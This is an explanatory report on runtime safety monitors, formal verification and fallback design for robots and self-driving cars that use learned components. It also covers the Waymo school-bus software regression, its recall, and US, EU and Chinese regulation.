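In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An onboard system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a general design in which a separate mechanism lets the main controller's commands through unless they would make the machine unsafe. The main controller in this case was the pilot, but it could also be a neural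 network.

The best-known version is the simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, which may be learned; a simpler backup controller that keeps the machine safe; and a decision module that switches to the backup when it detects an unsafe action. The backup doesn't have to do the job well, so for the pallet vehicle it could just brake in a straight line.

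The decision module has to switch early enough for the backup to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to allow for the time between checks by adding a margin based on how fast the machine's state can change. At 1.5 metres per second, the pallet vehicle needs almost 1.6 metres to stop and travels another 0.15 metres between checks a tenth of a second apart, so the module should order braking when an obstacle is about 1.7 metres away.

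Engineers can replace or retrain the learned controller without repeating the proof, because the proof does not depend on it. However, the proof assumes a mathematical model of the machine. If a dusty floor reduces a vehicle's braking from 1 to 0.8 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs almost 1.9 metres to stop, so a limit of 1.7 metres is too short.

Sometimes the backup is also too complex to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. At each step, the software tests whether the backup's planned commands would keep the machine safe. If they would not, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, this method provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks that occasionally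 gave unsafe commands.

### Keeping a safe distance from people

Factories use a similar check, called speed and separation monitoring, for robot arms that work near people. The arm must slow down or stop before a person comes closer than the protective distance. ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula that can be written as

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other. T_r is the time the robot takes to detect the person and react, T_s is the time it then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the zone before the sensor responds, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

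Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the standard's default when the system does not measure walking speed. The arm is moving at 1.0 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then stops in 0.4 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Robot moves while reacting | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
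| Robot moves while stopping | Half of 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Reach and measurement error | Assumed | 0.34 |
| Total | | 1.70 |

Each extra 0.1 seconds of detection delay adds 0.26 metres to the protective distance, because the person and the robot both keep moving at full speed. If a detector that processes ten images a second misses the person in five images in a row, the protective distance grows from 1.7 to 3 metres. An arm that still uses the 1.7-metre limit could then hit the person.

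Slowing the arm to 0.25 metres per second, with the same braking strength, reduces the protective distance to 0.88 metres. The arm can therefore slow down as someone approaches and keep working, instead of stopping whenever anyone comes within 1.7 metres.

The formula protects people only from hazards that depend on distance. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas notes that pouring hot water is fine over a mug but not over someone's hand. His co-author Alexander Robey says that shutting down at preset limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks. Anticipating most risks is still more realistic for a pallet vehicle than for a household robot that accepts any instruction.

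### Control barrier functions

Switching to a backup can be abrupt. A control barrier function lets engineers limit commands gradually instead. They choose a function h of the machine's state that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge, the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall any further. A machine that starts inside the safe region therefore stays there, provided that a permitted command always exists and the model is accurate.

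Suppose the pallet vehicle must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 0.5. When the vehicle approaches at speed v, h falls at the same rate, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α × (d − 0.5)

With α set to 1 per second, the speed limit is 1.5 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, 0.5 at 1 metre and zero at 0.5 metres. At 1 metre, the filter reduces a learned planner's output of 1.2 metres per second to 0.5 and leaves an output of 0.3 unchanged.

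This example assumes the vehicle can change speed instantly. Following the limit down from 1.5 metres per second would require braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, which is more than its brakes can provide. Reducing α to two-thirds lowers the required braking to 1 metre per second squared, but the vehicle then has to start slowing 2.75 metres from the wall. Engineers can instead include the braking distance in h, which lets the vehicle keep its speed for longer. Finding a suitable function is much harder for a walking robot, whose legs, balance and footing all affect one another.

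### Detecting unfamiliar input

Checking distance and speed limits does not show whether a learned component is receiving images like those it was trained on. Engineers can check for this by comparing the outputs of several networks, or by training another network to estimate how likely an image is given the training data.

A generative model can assign a high likelihood to images unlike those it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. A monitor that accepted every image with a high likelihood would have accepted the house numbers.

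False alarms are another problem. If a monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects 1% of them, it raises six false alarms a minute. Waiting for three rejections in a row would remove many of these, but it would add 0.2 seconds of delay, so the robot arm would need another 0.52 metres of protective distance. Unfamiliar images are also not always the ones that make the person detector fail. A new poster on the warehouse wall may trigger the monitor without affecting the detector, and the detector may miss someone in an ordinary scene.

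Sinha and colleagues ask what "unfamiliar" means for a generalist robot whose model learned from the internet. They add that comparing several networks takes too much computing power for models of that size. Narrow AI has an advantage because a warehouse detector has a known set of training images and is often small enough to run several copies for comparison.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a component's past errors to set a margin with a statistical guarantee. Suppose engineers compare the pallet vehicle's prediction of where a worker will be in one second with the worker's true position at that time, on 99 separate occasions. They sort the errors from smallest to largest, and the 95th is 0.6 metres. The vehicle then stays at least 0.6 metres from each predicted position.

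If the next occasion resembles the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The worker therefore has at least a 95% probability of being inside the circle. This holds even if the predictor is poor, because larger errors produce a larger circle.

A 95% guarantee is weak protection, though. If a vehicle meets 200 workers a day, ten of them could be outside their circles. For a 99.9% guarantee, engineers would need at least 999 recorded occasions, and hundreds of consecutive images of one worker would not count as separate ones. Like calibration, the guarantee holds only on average, so errors can be more common in some situations.

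The guarantee can fail if conditions change, for example if engineers recorded the errors during the day shift and night-shift workers move faster. The vehicle can also cause such a change if it starts passing closer to workers, who may then jump aside more often and become harder to predict. Adaptive versions enlarge the circle after misses and shrink it after successes. They control the long-run average error rate, but they can't guarantee any particular prediction.

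Some tests of conformal prediction on robots have been encouraging. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Rachel Luo and colleagues applied it to a driver-warning system and a robotic grasping task. The share of unsafe situations that got no warning stayed below a chosen limit, and there were few false alarms. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues used it to determine when robots with language-model planners should ask a person. The robots reached their target success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than other methods needed. These experiments tested specific tasks, so they do not show how well the guarantee holds over months of changing conditions. Sinha and colleagues also warn that a robot that asks for help too often can overwhelm its operators.

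### What a proof about a neural network covers

Formal verification can prove that a network has a property for every input in a specified range, whereas tests only sample its behaviour. Early work used networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 45 such networks, each with 300 neurons, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as turning left. The system follows the advice with the lowest score.

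Guy Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several properties of these networks. One was that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft being advised, within stated ranges of distance and speed. No amount of testing could establish this, because those ranges contain infinitely many combinations of inputs.

The proofs rely on calculating bounds and splitting the problem into cases. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a network's output never exceeds 1.5. The network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and adds the outputs of two neurons. Neuron A outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and neuron B outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. Each neuron can output at most 1, so the first bound on the total is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. If the engineer treats positive and negative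 values of x separately, one neuron outputs 0 in each case, so the total is at most 1, which proves the claim.

With 300 neurons, such splitting could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so a good verification tool has to rule out most of them without examining each one. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed under two minutes per check.

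The competition's main track contained 3,373 problems. The table shows the four highest-scoring tools.

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came close behind. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid example of a violation. Most of these failures came from an unfinished tool with a late bug, but even the winner had one. A claimed proof is therefore only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to output their proofs so that other programs can check them.

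### Why proofs about pixels are not proofs about pedestrians

The five ACAS Xu inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe a dangerous encounter as a range of numbers, but no such range describes every image that contains a pedestrian. Most proofs about image networks start from one photograph and show that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Such a proof does not cover replacing an orange vest with a grey coat, because that changes many pixels by far more.

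Even small changes to an image can make a proof impossible. One of the networks in the competition that researchers had trained specifically to make proofs easier classified 57% of unaltered test images correctly. When each pixel's brightness could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3%, a verification tool could prove that the answer stayed correct for only 35% of the images. The tool ran out of time on about 1%, so most of the gap came from small changes that made the network give a wrong answer.

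Another set of problems, MetaRoom, involved movements of an indoor robot's camera. These are closer to what a robot encounters, but the movements were only around a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the pallet vehicle covers in about seven millionths of a second. The competition's object-detection problems used a cut-down network and images only 52 pixels wide, and the task was to determine whether at least one box would still identify the object.

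Researchers can describe larger changes by connecting an image generator to the network. In one set of problems, the generator drew a vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings. A verification tool could then check whether a second network estimated the distance correctly across a range of those numbers. But the proof covers only images the generator can draw. If a similar generator for warehouses could not draw a person on a ladder, the proof would not cover images of one.

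A proof about a network also has to account for the machine it controls. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition in which tools analyse a neural controller together with the machine's equations of motion. In one problem, a car ahead brakes suddenly, and the tool must check whether the following car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The controller receives the exact distance to the car ahead, with no camera or detector involved. Such a proof can show that the controller responds correctly to accurate measurements, but not that it will receive them.

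### Monitors that inherit perception errors

Runtime monitors have the same weakness if they get their measurements from the robot's own perception software. When the detector misses a worker, the separation monitor has no distance to measure and allows full speed. The barrier function uses the distance to the wrong object, and conformal prediction puts no circle around the worker. Similarly, a monitor in the Cruise car that hit a bus might have allowed the car's speed if it had relied on the car's prediction that the bus would keep moving.

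A mediocre independent sensor can protect people better than a flawless monitor that uses only the detector's output. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000. The monitor will miss that person too. A separate sensor that misses one person in 100, for unrelated reasons, would reduce the combined miss rate to one in 100,000.

The system that saved the F-16 largely avoids this problem because it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, which stays fixed. A stored map could not show where workers are, because they move around.

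Engineers can also make the monitor treat any space hidden from the sensors as if someone were there. If a pillar 1 metre ahead could hide a worker, the pallet vehicle would have to slow from 1.5 to about 1.1 metres per second to be able to stop before reaching it. This would protect a worker who stepped out and stood still, but the vehicle would have to go even slower to protect one who kept walking towards it. The vehicle would lose time at every pillar, and this precaution does not help with hazards its sensors cannot detect, such as a wet floor.

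### Fallbacks other than stopping

A backup controller also needs a safe action to take. Stopping usually works for a pallet vehicle on a level floor, but a two-legged robot may fall if it cuts power to its motors, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. Stopping a car can also create a new danger, as the mass stop in Wuhan showed.

The right fallback depends on which parts still work. If the pallet vehicle's camera fails but its scanner works, it could drive slowly to a marked parking bay. If the scanner fails, it should stop at once, because nothing else reliably protects people in its path. If it loses only its wireless connection, it could leave the aisle before parking. Engineers have to test each response with the relevant part disabled, because a plan to reach the parking bay won't work if it relies on the failed camera.

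Designers also have to decide when normal operation can resume. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional simplex design stays in control permanently once it takes over, so one false alarm could end a delivery robot's working day. Phan and colleagues let the learned controller take over again and retrain it to issue fewer unsafe commands. They tested this on systems including a wheeled rover and an artificial pancreas. The threshold for resuming should be stricter than the one for switching to the backup, because otherwise the robot may keep alternating between the two controllers.

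Some failures leave no time for any fallback. If a gripper suddenly loses its hold, software cannot catch the object. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, therefore try to limit the damage in advance by choosing a safer path. Their planner minimises

movement cost + w × (probability of harm × severity)

added up over each step of the path and each object that the failure could affect. The probability assumes that a failure has occurred, and w determines how much harm matters compared with efficiency. A robot carrying hot water past a person might hold the bottle on the far side, even though this takes a longer movement.

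They tested the idea on four paths for a simulated arm that moved an object across a tabletop. They ran each path 60 times, with a 25% chance that the arm would drop the object. The table compares the predicted cost of harm with the average in the simulations.

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Simulated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.40 |
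| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

With w set to 1, path 2 has the lowest total predicted cost, at 1.71, so the planner would choose it. But path 2 caused the most harm in the simulations, about 14 times as much as path 3, whose predicted total was only slightly higher. The predictions are based on how much objects overlap when viewed from above, and may not account for objects bouncing or rolling. With only about 15 drops per path, chance may also explain some of the difference.

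The planner also needs information about what every nearby object is and how easily it would break, so it still depends on unreliable perception. A warehouse could use a simpler version in which the site manager marks the fire exits on the pallet vehicle's map and the planner adds a penalty for every second the vehicle spends in front of one.

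## Incident reports, software fixes and law after deployment

Some faults get past every test and monitor and appear only once robots are in use. Correcting one requires someone to detect an incident and engineers to find the cause. The company should then restrict what its robots do until it has a remedy, change the software, retest it, and check that the fault no longer occurs in use. Public records cover most of these steps for a fault that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses. A year after Waymo finished installing its fix, US regulators are still asking whether it worked.

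### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), from the regulator NHTSA, describes the car coming out of a side street, passing in front of the bus close to students who were getting off, and turning left around it.

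Austin's school district, which has cameras on all its buses, had documented 19 Waymo violations by late November. In one, the Waymo car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Children were visible in seven of the first 22 videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026).

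Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

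Engineers call this a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work. The feature for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average. Testing either one alone could easily have missed the problem. Waymo did not say whether the changed part was a learned component.

The flaw probably does not explain every violation. Austin's count starts in the first week of classes in August and Atlanta's in May, but the release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September. Waymo linked 12 citations to the flaw, the earliest from 25 September. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations therefore have no published cause, although some citations may have reached the company late.

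### The fix and the refused restriction

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first incident it later links to the flaw |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an urgent update |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the update on all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours |
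| 1 December | Waymo has received 20 citations in Austin since the school year began |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 11 December – 12 January 2026 | Austin records four more violations, which brings its total to 24 |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an inquiry |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

Waymo kept operating its cars during the hours when the school district had asked it to keep them off the road, 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company had complied with the request. The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo believed its updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

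The requested restriction would have stopped Waymo's service for just over eight hours each school day, but it would have protected most children regardless of how the software behaved. A smaller restriction, such as keeping cars off streets with bus stops at those times, might have provided much of the same protection. NHTSA (2026) recorded that Waymo did restrict its cars after the flood in San Antonio, while it was still working on a permanent remedy.

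In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. A district official told School Transportation News that the cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

Waymo filed the recall more than three weeks after every car had received the update, so the recall did not change any car's software. The filing put on record what the defect was and when the company considered it fixed, which gave NHTSA a specific claim to check.

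### Did the fix work?

NHTSA opened the recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports" (quoted in Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

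The size of that majority is not public because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. The two periods compared also differ greatly in length. If there had been 20 violations in the 13 school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 35 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by 44%. A lower rate would still not mean that the fix had removed the defect.

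Austin's figures are too small to show whether the fix reduced violations. The district counted 19 violations in about 13 weeks before the fix was complete, and five more by 12 January, in roughly five school weeks excluding holidays. At the earlier rate there would have been about seven in those five weeks, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The violation on 12 January followed a remote agent's wrong answer, so it may have had a different cause from the earlier ones.

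In its reply to the query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, it is much better evidence than the figures from the first winter. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and the query. Twenty weeks without a violation would rule out a rate above about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025, assuming that the district's cameras kept working and Waymo's cars met buses as often as before. The first update may therefore have been inadequate and later ones successful. The query could confirm this.

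The company also says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Austin cites human drivers thousands of times a year, but in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026), an assistant police chief pointed out that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. His comparison is unfair to Waymo because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for each car's number of encounters, but the company's public statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gives only "thousands" a week.

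Another Waymo fix appears to have been inadequate. After cars drove into freeway construction zones, the company updated its whole fleet by 29 June. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways after more such incidents, including three in Burlingame. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped freeway service across the country and filed a new recall on 19 November, before it had a remedy, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt. The new incidents may have a different cause from the earlier ones.

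### Why a fix is hard to confirm

A short test cannot confirm that a rare fault has been fixed. Suppose a car wrongly passes one in every 1,000 stopped buses. Engineers might stage 100 encounters in a car park in four hours, but a car that still had the fault would have about a 90% chance of completing them all without a violation. The engineers would need about 3,000 violation-free encounters to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

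A fleet that meets thousands of buses a week could reach that number quickly, but only if the company can tell which encounters were violations. If the software fails to recognise a bus's signals, it may also fail to log the mistake. Austin's bus cameras were valuable because they did not depend on Waymo's software.

Retraining a learned component creates a further difficulty, because the same weights affect its response to many different images. Imagine that the pallet vehicle's person detector uses just two features, each measured from 0 to 1, and reports a person when

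3 × (body outline) + 1 × (orange colour)

is at least 2. A crouching worker in an orange vest has an outline of 0.4 and a colour of 0.6, which gives 1.8, so the detector misses the worker. Engineers add pictures of crouching workers and retrain. The weights change from 3 and 1 to 2.4 and 2, and the crouching worker now scores 2.16. But a standing visitor in a grey coat, with an outline of 0.8 and no orange, drops from 2.4 to 1.92. The update has fixed one failure and introduced another.

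A real network may have millions of weights, so nobody can work out in advance which other answers will change. The average score can also hide new errors. If the old detector misses 100 people in a test and the new one misses 80, the new one may have found 50 of those 100 but missed 30 people whom the old one detected. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) call these new errors negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*. The disagreements between the copies of ResNet-50 suggest that even retraining on the same data with a new random seed could cause many of them.

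Engineers can look for negative flips by running both versions on the same recorded scenes and examining every case that only the old version handled correctly. They should also keep each past failure as a permanent test. However, a recorded scene does not change in response to the robot. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version, the people in the recording still move as they did before, so engineers also need simulation or supervised trials.

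### Who has to report what

The school-bus violations exposed a gap in US reporting rules. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but driving past a school bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. A company's crash report prompted the inquiry into the Santa Monica collision that injured a child, which began five days after the collision, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Media reports prompted the school-bus inquiry, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and the agency inferred from Waymo's mileage that other violations were likely.

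The table compares the main federal duties for different robots in the United States.

| Robot | Who reports to whom | What must be reported | What can go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Company to NHTSA | Crashes above set thresholds | Dangerous driving without a crash |
| Factory or warehouse robot | Employer to the workplace-safety regulator, OSHA | Deaths within 8 hours; hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses within 24 | Near misses and lesser injuries |
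| Surgical robot | Manufacturer to the Food and Drug Administration | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | Events the manufacturer never learns about |
| Pavement delivery robot | No dedicated federal system | Depends on state and city rules | Potentially most incidents |

Only the medical device duty in the table clearly covers malfunctions that hurt nobody. Workplace reports are less useful for finding software faults, because the employer must describe the injury but doesn't have to identify the software version. A manufacturer with vehicles in 200 warehouses may never hear about a near miss at one of them unless its contract requires the operator to report it.

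Once NHTSA opens an inquiry, it can demand far more than a crash report contains. It asked Waymo for the software version involved in each incident, video of any remote assistance, and a reconstruction of the paths the car had planned and predicted. It also asked for a list of relevant design changes made since March 2020 and those expected in the next 120 days. A company that refuses can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

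### What the AI Incident Database can show

Public databases fill some of the gaps. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists three robotaxi incidents, each compiled from one to four reports. One is the mass stoppage in Wuhan. In another, from December 2025, a robotaxi run by the company Hello struck two people in Zhuzhou, China, trapping one underneath until bystanders and police lifted the car.

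An engineer could learn from the Zhuzhou entry that Cruise's accident was not the only one in which a robotaxi trapped someone, and add that situation to a hazard analysis. But the database cannot show how often this happens, because the entries give no mileage and exist only where somebody published a report. A company with three entries may be more dangerous than one with none, or it may operate where journalists pay more attention. Near misses inside warehouses are especially unlikely to appear. Many entries also describe what "reportedly" happened, so investigators can use them as leads but not to establish a cause.

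### The law in the United States

Federal law does not require NHTSA to approve driving software before a company uses it. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection, and they include no general test of whether software drives competently. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must report and remedy it, and NHTSA can investigate or order a recall.

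States regulate driving itself. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that state legislatures are therefore responsible for dealing with the conduct of computerised drivers. California requires permits and can suspend or limit them, as it did with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo's freeway driving in 2026, while Texas has fewer restrictions. The NTSB can investigate and recommend changes but cannot enforce them. Its school-bus inquiry was expected to take 12 to 14 months, so the conclusions may not appear until early 2027.

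EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time. The procedures were designed for parts that a mechanic replaces once. A new software release soon replaces the version that fixed a defect, so a regulator would need evidence that later versions preserve the fix.

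### The law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers factory arms and warehouse vehicles, but not ordinary road cars, which need type approval under separate laws. For most machines, the manufacturer can assess compliance itself. An independent body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions, as well as such systems when they are built into a machine.

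For the pallet vehicle, the need for this assessment depends on what protects people. If the laser scanner provides all the required protection and the learned detector only helps the vehicle choose efficient routes, the detector should not need the assessment. If the manufacturer relies on the detector to protect a worker on a ladder, it performs a safety function. Even then, people could dispute whether the detector is "self-evolving", because engineers may train it before sale and then keep its weights fixed.

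The regulation also covers changes after sale. Machines must be able to log the versions of safety software installed on them and keep that log for five years after each upload. A change that the manufacturer did not plan can count as a substantial modification if it creates a hazard that requires new protective measures. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine.

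The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that is covered by listed EU laws, including machinery law, and needs an independent assessment. The provider must then manage risks, check the training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and report serious incidents. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one, which makes some retraining easier.

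These duties were due to apply to products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and the EU has since postponed them. Manufacturers need to check the amended Act as well as the 2024 text to see how it now fits with the Machinery Regulation, which still applies from January 2027.

### China's response to the Wuhan stoppage

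China is preparing a mandatory national standard for automated driving that addresses the kind of failure suspected in Wuhan. Its drafters finished the version for approval on 16 June 2026, according to ifeng. Under this version, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system would have to respond reasonably and could not leave the problem to remote staff.

This would stop a company from treating remote assistance as its only fallback. It would not necessarily rule out what the cars did in Wuhan, since a car can also stop in a traffic lane without remote help. That depends largely on whether regulators consider such a stop "reasonable" on an elevated road at night. China allowed robotaxis again in July after a suspension of several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

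### Approval before deployment or correction afterwards

Supporters of approval before deployment argue that correcting failures afterward exposes the public to risk while a company finds its mistakes. The children in Austin had not agreed to take part in a test. Some hazards are also easy to foresee, since every US city has school buses. A regulator could require a company to show how its vehicles handle school buses in thousands of simulated encounters before carrying passengers.

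Approving a robot once would not have prevented this fault, however, because the August update introduced it. A regulator would have had to review that update as well. Waymo finished installing the urgent fix 18 days after deciding on it, but if each review took three months, the known flaw would have stayed on the road into the following year.

The main argument for correcting failures after deployment is that testing before launch cannot reveal most rare failures, while a fleet can encounter them within weeks and every robot in it can receive the same fix. Delaying deployment also leads to more deaths if the robots are safer than the people they replace. But this argument holds only if someone detects the failures, the company limits the danger in the meantime, and the fix works. In Austin, the bus cameras detected the failures, but Waymo refused the restriction that the district wanted,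 and violations continued after the update.

Correction after deployment is even weaker in warehouses and factories, where near misses seldom reach a regulator and one manufacturer's machines are spread among many employers. This is a good reason for the EU to require independent assessment of learned safety functions there. A factory robot also usually works in a smaller operating domain than a robotaxi, so an assessor can examine more of the situations it will encounter.

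Regulators can combine the two approaches by approving the procedure for changing software along with the first version. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan for future changes and, once the agency approves it, make those changes without a new application each time. A robotaxi permit could similarly require every software release to pass a fixed set of school-bus tests, and keep the cars away from bus stops during school hours after a second violation in a month. The company could lift that restriction once its cars had completed 3,000 encounters without a violation, with safety drivers on board and the bus cameras as an independent check.
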